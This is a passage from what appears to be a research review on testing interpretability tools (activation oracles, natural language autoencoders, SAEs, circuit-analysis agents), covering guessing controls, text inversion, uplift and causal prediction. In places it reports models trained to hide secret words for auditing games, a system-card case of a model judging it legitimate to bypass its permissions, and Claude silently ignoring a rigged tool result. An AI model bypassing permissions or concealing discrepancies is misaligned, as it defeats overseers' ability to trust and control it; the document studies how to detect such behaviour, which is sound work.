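The answer key also contains doubtful entries. The "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M behaves that way in only 42% of cases. It was noticed because the agent's experiments didn't consistently show the pattern. In the box task, the experts had described 40 heads as fetching the right object. Over 500 prompts, one of these, head 15.5, attended most to the right object 90% of the time, but head 14.13 did so only 2% of the time and head 24.5 only 17%. In 66% of cases, head 24.5's output most strongly promoted one of the wrong objects.

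### Memory or evidence?

A good score could also come from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed all three Name Mover Heads and all four S-Inhibition Heads by number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, with some mistakes. Claude didn't recognise the study of the box task, but it guessed an algorithm broadly similar to the published one.

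The agent's ordinary output gave no sign of this. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the IOI task, it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers were imperfect. A researcher who hadn't asked about the circuit directly could easily have mistaken the results for original work.

Haklay and colleagues then tested whether Claude was using the experiments at all. They shuffled each tool's results and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

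(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result.

The agent receives the real results at α = 0 and only noise at α = 1. Both the agent and the single pass got much worse once α exceeded 0.7. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Claude was only reciting the published paper from memory, because the noise should then have made little difference.

Accuracy hardly changed below α = 0.7. Claude may have used its memory to fill in what the noise obscured, or it may still have been able to find the pattern in the noisy results. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the recipient's name. At α = 0.5, that name keeps about 0.43, and the shuffling usually puts another 0.43 on a random word. The two look equally important on a single prompt, but over ten prompts the random word keeps changing, so the recipient's name stands out. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.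 The drop in accuracy at high noise doesn't rule out memory either, because strong misleading evidence could have overridden a correct memory. Running the same test on a circuit Claude has never encountered would help, because any robustness there would have to come from the evidence.

### Swapping weights between heads

Haklay and colleagues also looked for a way to evaluate the groups without relying on experts. Their idea is that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (the key and query matrices, KQ) and another that determines what it writes (the value and output matrices, OV). The team swapped each set separately between two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). The distance between heads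 h₁ and h₂ is

dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV),

based on 40 prompts from the task. For example, if swapping the KQ weights gave a divergence of 0.04 and swapping the OV weights gave 0.16, the distance would be ½ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.3.

A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The silhouette score measures this. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

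s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score for a grouping is the average over all heads. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.5, then s = 0.4. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

The measure covers only attention heads. On five of the tasks, the average scores were:

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
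| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups are better than random ones on every task, so its descriptions contain some information about which heads work alike. Its groups are clearly worse than the experts' on three of the five tasks. The agent has no reliable advantage over the single pass here either. On IOI in GPT-2 Small it scores 0.11 higher, but scores varied by about that much between runs.

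Some runs did much better than the average. The best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16. A researcher could run an agent several times and keep the grouping with the highest silhouette score. On some tasks, though, that grouping may not be the one closest to the experts'. The rank correlation between the silhouette score and agreement with the experts was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 Small but only 0.03 in Pythia-160M.

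The measure has other limits. Two heads that barely affect the output would appear similar even if they did different things. Because the score ignores the descriptions, an agent could sort the heads correctly and still describe every group wrongly. And an agent that remembered the experts' groups from a published paper would match the experts' score without learning anything from its experiments.

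## Telling reading from guessing

Claude could list the main heads of the IOI circuit without running any experiments. An explainer's correct answer may therefore not depend on the activation or experiments it is supposed to be based on, and counting correct answers can't detect this. The explainer could instead be guessing common concepts or relying on the input text, cues in the question, published results, or knowledge it shares with the target model. Each of these has a control that can detect it.

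### Where correct answers can come from

An explainer that often mentions common concepts will sometimes be right by luck. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies an NLA to models each fine-tuned around one word, and counts how often the explanations for each model mention the other models' words. These mentions were rare except for "book" and "song". With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for models whose word was something else, so an NLA that had detected nothing could still have scored about 40% on the "book" model. This count is a mismatched-activation control, which measures how often an explainer gives an answer for activations where that answer is wrong.

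The question can also contain clues to the answer. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle four options for how a model's reasoning was about to change. A language model that saw only the options and a fragment such as ". Wait" chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Researchers can detect such clues by asking the question without an activation.

The wording of a question can also mislead an activation reader. Li and colleagues gave one a passage about a New Zealand coin and asked for the official currency, adding that it "must be" the shekel, and the reader answered the shekel. When they suggested the forint but said they weren't sure, it correctly answered the New Zealand dollar. Repeating a question with a wrong suggestion is an easy way to check whether the answer depends on the wording.

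Text inversion is harder to rule out, because an oracle can recover the input text from the activation and infer the answer from that text. Jakkli and colleagues took about 2,300 points where a model working on arithmetic problems was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and asked an oracle why. Roughly 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the team removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

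They also edited the earlier reasoning to change why the model backtracked, but kept the tokens that supplied the activations the same. In one case, the model had checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer correctly changed to mention digits, but "units digit" appeared just before the tokens whose activations it was reading. Across 15 edited examples, whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from the text immediately before those tokens.

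Recall of published results is mainly a problem for agents that study well-known models, as in the IOI analysis. The surest control is a target that the explainer can't have seen in training. Researchers can train a new model after the explainer's training cutoff, or build a network around an invented concept.

Shared knowledge is a particular problem for activation oracles because an oracle is usually a copy of its target. The conference version of Jakkli's work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, treats it as a confound separate from text inversion. The team tested Qwen3 models that know about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but lie about them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle correctly reported that the model was hiding information, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well on most prompts and sometimes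 gave more detail.

The oracle sometimes revealed more censored information without activations than with them. Jakkli and colleagues think that training the oracle to answer questions partly undid Qwen's censorship. A researcher who tested the oracle only with activations could easily have concluded that it was extracting hidden knowledge from them.

### What each control misses

No single control covers all of these possibilities.

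| Control | What it exposes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | Cues in the question, the explainer's own knowledge | Text inversion; an explainer trained with activations may also behave oddly without one |
| Mismatched activation | Common concepts, favourite answers | Text inversion, if the mismatched activation also comes from a different text |
| Random vector | The same as a mismatched activation | Guesses that the explainer makes only when the input resembles a real activation |
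| Input text alone | Text inversion, and shared knowledge if the text reader has it too | Answers that need more text, or a better reader, than the baseline has |
| Untrained explainer | Accuracy that doesn't depend on the explainer's training | Guessing habits acquired during that training |
| Fact planted in the weights and absent from the text | Text inversion, shared knowledge | Fine-tuning may leave an unusually strong trace |
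| Invented or unnamed concept | Recall, common concepts, shared knowledge | An explainer may detect the concept but have no word for it |
| Target trained after the explainer's data ends | Recall, shared knowledge | New facts that can be predicted from old ones |

The last control is also hard to apply to an oracle or an NLA built from the target model, because the copy has already been trained on the same data as the target. It works better for agents and labelling models.

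The result can depend on how much text the baseline model sees. Jakkli and colleagues tested a language model on 181 questions about backtracking. It answered none correctly when it saw only the tokens the activations came from, and 51 when it also saw the original problem. A researcher who ran only the first baseline would have greatly overestimated how much the oracle read from the activations.

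A mismatched activation is most informative when the text stays the same and only the model's state differs. In their test for missing information, Jakkli and colleagues used 54 neutral phrases that appeared in the model's work on both complete and incomplete problems. For 53 of the phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict in both cases, so its answers almost never depended on whether the model had the information it needed.

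The same idea applies to scores that aren't accuracies. Dingeto compares each NLA reconstruction with activations from other inputs, and uses the average similarity as a floor:

score = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor).

If the raw similarity is 0.90 and the floor is 0.60, the score is 0.75. A target network with random weights provides a similar floor for labels, and automatic labels often scored about as well on such networks as on trained ones.

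An explainer tested on planted facts may recognise the fine-tuned model without reading the fact. Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes that identified almost perfectly which word a model was hiding. However, activations from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes could have learned to tell the models apart by any trace that fine-tuning had left. To rule this out, researchers can fine-tune several models on each word and keep some of them only for testing.

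### Measuring uplift

A set of controls becomes a measurement when researchers subtract the best one from the explainer's score. Uplift is the accuracy that the real activation adds over the best guessing baseline:

uplift = A_real − max(A_none, A_mismatched, A_text, A_untrained),

where each A is the accuracy on the same questions.

In an invented example, an auditor has 200 transcripts from a model with a hidden instruction about cooking, law, medicine or sport. An oracle names the right topic in 140 cases (70%), well above the 25% expected from random choice. The auditor then runs the controls.

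| Set-up (invented) | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained explainer, real activation | 60 | 30% |
| Oracle, no activation | 84 | 42% |
| Oracle, activation from another transcript | 90 | 45% |
| Plain model reading the transcript | 132 | 66% |
| Oracle, real activation | 140 | 70% |

The uplift is 70 − 66 = 4 points. The oracle does 25 points better with the right activation than with the wrong one, so it does use the activation. But the auditor could have got nearly all of that benefit by having an ordinary model read the transcript.

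Even the 4 points may be noise. Suppose the oracle alone was right on 24 transcripts and the text reader alone was right on 16. The standard error of the difference is about √(24 + 16) / 200, or 3.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10 points. With the same pattern of answers, the auditor would need nearly 500 transcripts to distinguish the uplift from zero. The highest score among several baselines will also be slightly inflated by luck, so it is better to choose the baseline on one set of questions and measure the uplift on another.

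Some published gains come from much smaller samples. Jakkli and colleagues asked only 15 four-option questions about reasoning. The oracle scored 66% and the model that saw only a fragment of text scored 47%, a difference of about three answers.

Results can also change for reasons unrelated to sampling. When Li and colleagues ran the same Patchscopes test one job at a time instead of in parallel, average accuracy rose from 38% to 49%. Confirming a gain of a few percentage points therefore requires repeated runs as well as more questions.

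A low uplift can also mean that the test was unsuitable. If the text baseline scores 95%, no explainer can have an uplift above 5 points, however well it reads activations. To find out whether an explainer can do more than recover the input text, researchers need questions that can't be answered from the text alone.

### Do descriptions convey privileged information?

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They first tested whether common benchmarks require privileged information. On the factual questions, a Llama-based reader tied with plain Llama at 64%. With Ministral, the reader averaged 61% and the plain model 68%.

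They then tested text inversion directly by training a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild input text from activations. When the model received the activations of every token, it recovered the text almost word for word. When it received only one activation, it kept the general form but often changed the details. For example, a team moving to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one moving to the Emirates Stadium. A plain Llama model then answered the factual questions using the text rebuilt from all the activations, and it also averaged 64%.

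This shows that text inversion could explain the reader's score, but not that the reader used it. To find out whether it did, the team needed facts that were in the target's weights but not in the input.

#### PersonaQA

The researchers built PersonaQA, a set of biographies and interviews about 72 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on these texts and gave it the prompt "My name is" followed by a person's name. They then had a reader, trained on LatentQA but not on the biographies, answer questions about that person from the target model's activations. Recovering the prompt from the activations would reveal only the name.

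There are three versions, which differ in how much a name gives away. The table shows accuracy on the country of origin, using Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Example | Plain model with the text | Trained reader with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 36% | 72% |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 2% | 3% |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0% | 0% |

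The reader scores 36 points higher than the plain model on the original version, where the facts match stereotypes about names. The 20-token limit also put the plain model at a disadvantage there, because its answers were often too long. The reader's advantage disappears in the shuffled version, where the stereotypes no longer help.

The most revealing check scored the reader's answers about the shuffled target against the original countries, and 94% matched. For example, the target had learned that Mohammad Aziz was from France, but the reader gave the country it associated with the name. The reader evidently recovered the name, or something close to it, and supplied the country itself.

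On the fantasy version, the trained reader and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes. The target had learned these facts, since it correctly completed sentences about the country 86% of the time and about the other attributes 50% to 92% of the time. Someone could therefore get the facts by prompting the target, so they weren't privileged in the strict sense. PersonaQA tests whether the answer comes from the target or from the reader.

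Patchscopes scored 24% for sports and 27% for board games on the shuffled version, but most of its apparent advantage over chance came from having many guesses. It produces one answer for each layer of the explainer and counts as correct if any is right. When Li and colleagues gave a plain model the same number of attempts but no activations, it scored 19% on both.

#### Teaching the reader the same facts

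The reader may have failed because it lacked the vocabulary to describe an invented world. Li and colleagues therefore made a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people and trained the reader on some of them. It could then answer questions about others, averaging 24% accuracy across the six attributes, compared with 25% for a linear probe.

The next control undermines this result. It used the same reader on an ordinary Llama model that had never learned about the fantasy world. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but this one averaged 27%. Patchscopes averaged 35% with the informed target and 37% with the uninformed one. The control used names that the reader knew, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the reader could clearly present its own knowledge as the target's.

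These experiments are strong evidence against the particular readers they tested. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the readers were Patchscopes and models trained only on questions about system prompts. A reader trained on more varied data might learn to rely less on its own knowledge.

### Activation oracles on PersonaQA

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested this possibility with their activation oracles. The original data wasn't public, so they built a shuffled version with 500 texts about each of 100 people. They fine-tuned target models on it and used oracles trained only on the models from before fine-tuning, so the oracles had never learned the planted facts.

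On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained explainer to about 14% for an oracle with the full training mixture. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but its choice of training mixture made no measurable difference. Claude may have learned the facts in a way that was easier to read. The team also trained this oracle differently, updating all the weights instead of a small adapter.

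The gain on the open models is about 9 points over an untrained explainer, but some of it may come from better guessing. Shuffling reassigns answers among people without changing how common each answer is, so if ten of the 100 people liked football, an oracle that always answered "football" would get 10% on that question. Training might teach an oracle to give short, common answers like this, which an untrained explainer might not do. A fairer baseline would give the trained oracle another person's activations.

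It is also hard to judge how good 14% is, because nobody knows how much of the information the activations contain. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time. But when Karvonen, Chua and colleagues asked them yes-or-no questions about the same facts, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance. On the yes-or-no questions, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the models whose activations they were reading.

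A linear probe would normally give a rough ceiling, but many answers applied to only three to five people, too few to train one. The closest available figure is the 25% that Li's team got with probes on the larger fantasy set. A score of 14% would be more than half of a 25% ceiling but less than a fifth of an 80% one. The 25% isn't a true ceiling, though, because each probe used one activation per person and was trained on only 160 people.

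The target's own accuracy may be too high a standard for another reason. The target may retrieve Maria Silva's favourite food only when someone asks about food, not while it processes "My name is Maria Silva". The fact would then be in the weights but not in the activations that the oracle received, so no reader could recover it from them.

### Identical text, different answers

Comparing several models on the same text gives better evidence that explainers can read planted information. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used the NLA verbalizers Anthropic had released for four open models. They fine-tuned three copies of each model to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and applied the verbalizers without training them further.

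The three copies received the same user message and surrounding chat markers, which contained none of the three hidden words. Within that text, the explanations mentioned the copy's own hidden word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%, a difference of at least 9 percentage points.

Neither text inversion nor a general preference for common words can explain this pattern, because either would produce the same words for all three copies. The verbalizers also can't have learned the secrets in training, so their choice of words must have depended on information in the activations.

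It is less clear what the activations contained, because fine-tuning can leave a persistent trace. Bersia and Gaintseva found traces of the hidden word, though weaker ones, even on prompts about unrelated subjects. The verbalizer's result therefore shows that it can recover a planted word, but not that it can follow what a model is thinking from moment to moment. The oracle failed Jakkli's test with neutral phrases, which comes closer to measuring that ability.

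A control that shows no uplift doesn't prove that the activation lacks the information, since an oracle can learn to ignore a signal that a probe still detects. Researchers should therefore try a probe before drawing that conclusion.

### When recovering the text is enough

Defenders of these methods can rightly reply that text inversion is still a form of reading, since an explainer that recovers a sentence from a vector of a few thousand numbers has learned something true about that vector. An oracle can do this quite well. When Jakkli and colleagues asked one for the tokens that came before a stretch of reasoning, its F1 score was about 45%, compared with 19.5% for a language model that saw only that stretch.

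Recovering text is enough if the question is what information has reached a particular place in the network. In the IOI task, a researcher might want to know whether the activation at the final "to" contains the name "Mary". Reading the prompt can't answer this, because it shows only that the name was in the input. Li and colleagues accept that their factual benchmarks can serve this purpose by showing whether the model has discarded part of its input. Recovering text is also enough for someone who has stored activations but no longer has the text.

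A method that writes out the recovered text, like that of Zhao and colleagues, makes sense in these cases. Even before they added rewards for accuracy, it scored 0.46 on Llama activations, between the activation oracle's 0.42 and LatentQA's 0.48. Text inversion alone may therefore be enough for much of what direct readers achieve on such tests. A bad reconstruction still leaves some doubt, since the errors could come from the model doing the reconstruction.

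An auditor who already has the transcript gains little from this. They want to know what the model has concluded, what it is hiding or why it is about to change course, and the text may not contain the answer. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most useful for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. Text baselines should be weak for these models, so a high uplift would be easier to detect and more valuable.

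### A test protocol

Researchers can combine these controls in the following order:

1. Before running anything, write down the questions, the acceptable answers and the smallest uplift that would matter. Give every method the same number of attempts and the same length limit, and match whole words. Li's team found one apparent success on the fantasy data that was only part of a longer word.
2. Plant different facts in several copies of the target, with at least two copies for each fact. Include some invented names, and check that each copy can state its fact when asked.
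3. Run all the copies on identical text that doesn't contain the facts, and save their activations. Train a linear probe on some copies and test it on others, to estimate how much of the information is available.
4. Choose the layer, the token positions and the wording of the question on one group of copies. Keep the rest for the final test.
5. Run the explainer with the real activations, with no activation, and with activations from a copy that has a different fact. Then repeat the questions with a wrong suggestion in them.
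6. Give the full input text to a plain copy of the target and to a stronger model, and ask them the same questions. Run the untrained explainer as well.
7. Subtract the best baseline from the explainer's accuracy, and calculate an interval from the questions on which the two differ. Repeat the runs if the uplift is small.
8. For an agent, repeat the test on a network trained after the agent's data ends, with no published analysis. For an oracle or an NLA, repeat it on information that the target works out while processing the prompt, since a planted fact may be much easier to detect.

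## Testing whether an explanation predicts what changes behaviour

An explainer can pass every control for guessing and still be wrong about why a model behaved as it did. An explanation of behaviour usually combines three statements, which need different evidence:

- The activation contains X.
- The model uses X.
- X caused this output.

A probe, or an explainer that beats its guessing baseline, supports only the first statement. The second requires an intervention on the activation that shifts the output. The third requires evidence that the output on this particular input would have been different without X.

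One of Munigety's SAE features for GPT-2 Small shows that a feature's activation alone doesn't reveal how much the model uses it. The feature is active when Sid is the indirect object, as in "When Tom and Sid went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". Its average activation is 321 times as high when Sid is the indirect object as when Sid is the subject, which is excellent evidence that it responds to Sid in that role. Ablating it lowered the model's preference for "Sid" by 0.85 logits, so the model also uses it. Munigety then changed the wording to the pattern "After Tom and Sid arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to". The feature stayed strongly active, but ablating it now lowered the preference by only 0.08 logits, so the model had almost stopped using it.

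The third statement fails even with the original wording. The right name leads by about 3.7 logits on average, so the model would usually still answer "Sid" after losing 0.85. The recipient's identity still affects the answer, since swapping the names in the prompt would change it. The same information probably reaches the output by several routes. Anyone making a causal claim therefore has to specify whether they would change a word in the prompt, a single feature, or everything in the network that carries the information.

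### Collecting claims about causes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether tools for reading activations help with claims of the third kind. They used CHIVE, a pipeline of language models, to produce many claims of the form "feature X of the prompt drives behaviour Y", along with the right answers.

The team started with 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and sampled 30 responses to each from the target model. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of them, and wrote a yes-or-no question for recognising it. An Opus agent then proposed causes and edited the prompt to test them. After each edit, it sampled 30 new responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same question about each one.

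In the randomNum case, the agent showed that neutral parameter names removed the error, and it also tested other changes. Gemma still got the range wrong 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", and 20% of the time with "range" and "offset". Presenting the function without the surrounding code made little difference (93% wrong, against 87% originally). Adding a comment that explained what the parameters do reduced the error rate only to 73%. These results support the explanation that names suggesting a range mislead the model, and count against the surrounding code being responsible.

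Each investigation supplied up to two edits that changed the behaviour and two that did not. The false claims are plausible because they come from hypotheses the agent thought worth testing. A model that didn't know the results described each edit, so the wording couldn't reveal them. The team then balanced true and false claims and kept those with a concrete mechanism, an edit that changed only one thing, and a result an agent could reproduce. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 of 4,041 for Qwen3-8B. Using all the claims did not change the conclusions.

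Karvonen and colleagues determined the right answer only from the measured effect of each edit. They did not assume that the agent's written explanations were correct, since many probably leave out important causes.

### No gain from the tools

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and one claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In three other set-ups, it could also make up to five calls to one tool, which was an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. The activation oracle answered questions about a chosen stretch of the transcript. The NLA described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call, and the SAE returned the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their automatic labels. The predictor could not edit the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run the experiment it had to predict, or one close to it.

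The table gives AUROCs for the claims about Gemma, including repeats with two other predictors.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. When the team varied the number of calls and tokens for Opus, the differences from the transcript-only score ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, even when it reasoned in writing before answering. The team also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without any gain. A small sample or careless prompting is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The best achievable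 score is unknown, though, since some of these effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

To find out why the tools didn't help, the team took 479 claims whose edit had changed Gemma's behaviour and had a judge model look for any NLA explanation stating that the edited feature caused the behaviour. The judge found one for 3 claims (0.6%). Checking every token in the transcript, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to just 1.2%. The explanations usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but the transcript already contained both. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by only 0.001. The title of a separate experiment by jaisood, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, describes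 much the same gap.

The predictor did take the tools into account. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues report that an NLA explanation of the randomNum transcript described a random integer "between min and max", which helped the predictor recognise that the names were misleading. But other explanations misled it. When asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

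Overall, the tools made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on claims where the edit mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on claims where it didn't. When an explanation didn't state a cause, the predictor may have inferred that there was none. For example, Gemma wrote a story about secret charity work from the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity theme. The NLA's explanation at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and the predictor wrongly predicted that the word didn't matter.

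There is good reason to expect this kind of failure, because a causal claim is about what would happen in a different run of the model from the one the activation records. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the activations lack the causal relationship, in which case finding it would require access to the weights or a circuit, or whether better tools could extract it from the activations.

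They also trained models to predict the effects of edits without any tool. After training on nearly 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. But Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well after training on the same claims, so there is no sign that Qwen was using special access to its own internal state. Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but they misled strong models because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

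### Why the same tools help in auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators look for a behaviour or secret that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. All three kinds of tool have helped them do this. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools help because narrow fine-tuning leaves something in the activations that doesn't fit the context. If a model has been trained to hide the word "moon", for instance, an investigator can look for concepts that are active at the start of the assistant's turn but appear nowhere in the conversation. With natural behaviours, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. For example, "max" and "min" should show up in the activations for the randomNum function whether or not they mislead the model.

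This explanation fits the earlier results on hidden words, where NLA explanations of identical text mentioned whichever word a particular copy was hiding. However, the study didn't test it directly, and the two tasks differ in other ways. To find a secret word, an investigator needs only the first statement, that the activation contains the word, and doesn't have to work out which part of a prompt caused an output. A model that hides its secret also leaves few clues in the transcript, so a tool has more room to improve on the baseline.

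Researchers could separate these possibilities by training a model to misbehave in response to one of several phrases, putting all the phrases in the prompt, and asking the tools which one is responsible. If the tools detected the misbehaviour but not its trigger, the type of question would matter more than the fine-tuning. Researchers could also test the tools on natural behaviours whose cause is absent from the prompt. In one such case, Gemma misread an odd expression in some decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA explanations repeated this idea at every token without mentioning the decompiler, which led the predictor to conclude correctly that Gemma had memorised the association. The team chose this example by hand, so it is only weak evidence that tools do better when the cause is not in the prompt.

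Anthropic also uses these tools in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, often for questions that nobody can check independently. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the system cards tend to make claims about beliefs, for example that a model considered it legitimate to bypass its permissions. On its face, this claim is about what the activations contain, but it is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed its permissions without that belief, which is a causal claim. The behaviours in system cards are often more sophisticated than those in the study and may have clearer representations. Still, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims from these tools should be treated only as suggestive evidence for now. They also note that most system-card case studies have no transcript-only comparison, so it is unclear how much the tools added.

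### Reconstruction tests and intervention tests

An NLA's reconstruction score has a similar limitation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld compare it with an intervention test. In their example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had played some other role, the experiment could have shown that the explanation was wrong.

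Reconstruction doesn't test whether an explanation predicts what changes behaviour. Suppose an NLA generates the explanation that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Šekrst and Geld call the first part an identifying clause, because it picks out the activation, and the second a characterizing clause, because it describes what the activation does. The reconstructor may need only the identifying clause. If so, replacing the characterizing clause with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would hardly change the score. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because they predict different effects on the output.

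The argument shows that a good reconstruction doesn't establish what an activation does. A good reconstruction also doesn't establish that an explanation's claims about the input are true, since the NLA that learned from false statements still scored nearly as well as a normal one. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, trained a small module to edit a model's activations as if the user had added or removed a suggestion in the prompt. The module reproduced 20.4% of the change in the next-token probabilities of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B when trained to match the activations from the changed prompt, and 47.8% when trained to match those probabilities directly, even though its activations were then a worse match. The module produces no text, so this isn't a test of NLAs, but it shows that similar activations need not lead to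 similar behaviour.

The two kinds of clause may overlap. A statement that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" describes the activation's role, but it may also help identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld accept this and reply that such words raise the score only by moving the reconstruction closer to the activation, not by being true. However, nobody has measured how often true characterizing clauses produce better reconstructions than false ones. The deletion test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues covered only claims about the input. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld infer that the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning and not to truth, but we would expect the same result if both mattered.

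They also question how much the NLA steering experiments prove. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation altered Claude's choice of numbers, so the activation affects the choice. But the activation could represent a belief about the reward, the instructions themselves or a tendency towards certain answers, and all three predict the same result. This criticism is fair, and it is another case where incompatible explanations fit the same intervention.

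Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers report identifying clauses separately from characterizing clauses and test a sample of the characterizing ones. A researcher would edit one characterizing clause and run both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction didn't change, the clause would count as unverified. If it did, the researcher would add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changed as the clause predicts. The check is sensible but needs a comparison with an unrelated edit of similar strength. In the experiment on Gemma's wrong answers to maths problems, edits taken from a different problem corrected the answers almost as often as relevant edits did.

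### Tools as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of NLAs can accept most of these criticisms and reply that the explanations are only meant to suggest hypotheses, which other methods then test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend this workflow. In their example, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had secretly rigged to return 492. Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, supported this. A feature for answers ending in 91 was active before the tool call and outweighed one for answers ending in 92.

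Karvonen and colleagues doubt that investigators need a tool for this step. They described four behaviours from the NLA paper to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without giving the causes, and asked for the five likeliest explanations. Each model made ten attempts, and for every behaviour the cause suggested by the NLA was among the first three guesses at least six times. In the arithmetic case, both models put it first every time. Four cases are a small sample, and people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. But if a model can usually list the right cause among several candidates, the harder problem is choosing between them, which the tools did not help with.

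A tool should be more useful for hypotheses that a reader of the transcript would be unlikely to consider. Im and colleagues give an example, though their method is hand-built. They asked models to judge whether the author of a post was in the wrong, sometimes adding that the user thought so. The suggestion lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a keyword search found explicit mentions of it in only 113 of 500 responses. Their trained module's most important edits were concentrated on punctuation, line breaks and the words of the question. To test whether the suggestion acts through these tokens, they replaced the original model's activations there with those from the other version of the prompt. This patching reproduced 19.3% of the change in DeepSeek's output probabilities and 16.2% in Gemma 4's, about two to eight times as much as patching random tokens. The hypothesis was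 therefore partly right, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

Explanations are hardest to test for the questions where people most want these tools. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to verify explanations can't be followed for evaluation awareness and hidden objectives, because there is no independent check. That is somewhat too strong, because researchers can still edit prompts or activations and observe the effect. They can learn whether some internal state changes the behaviour, but it is much harder to show that "the model believes it is being tested" is the right description of that state.

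### From correlation to cause in five stages

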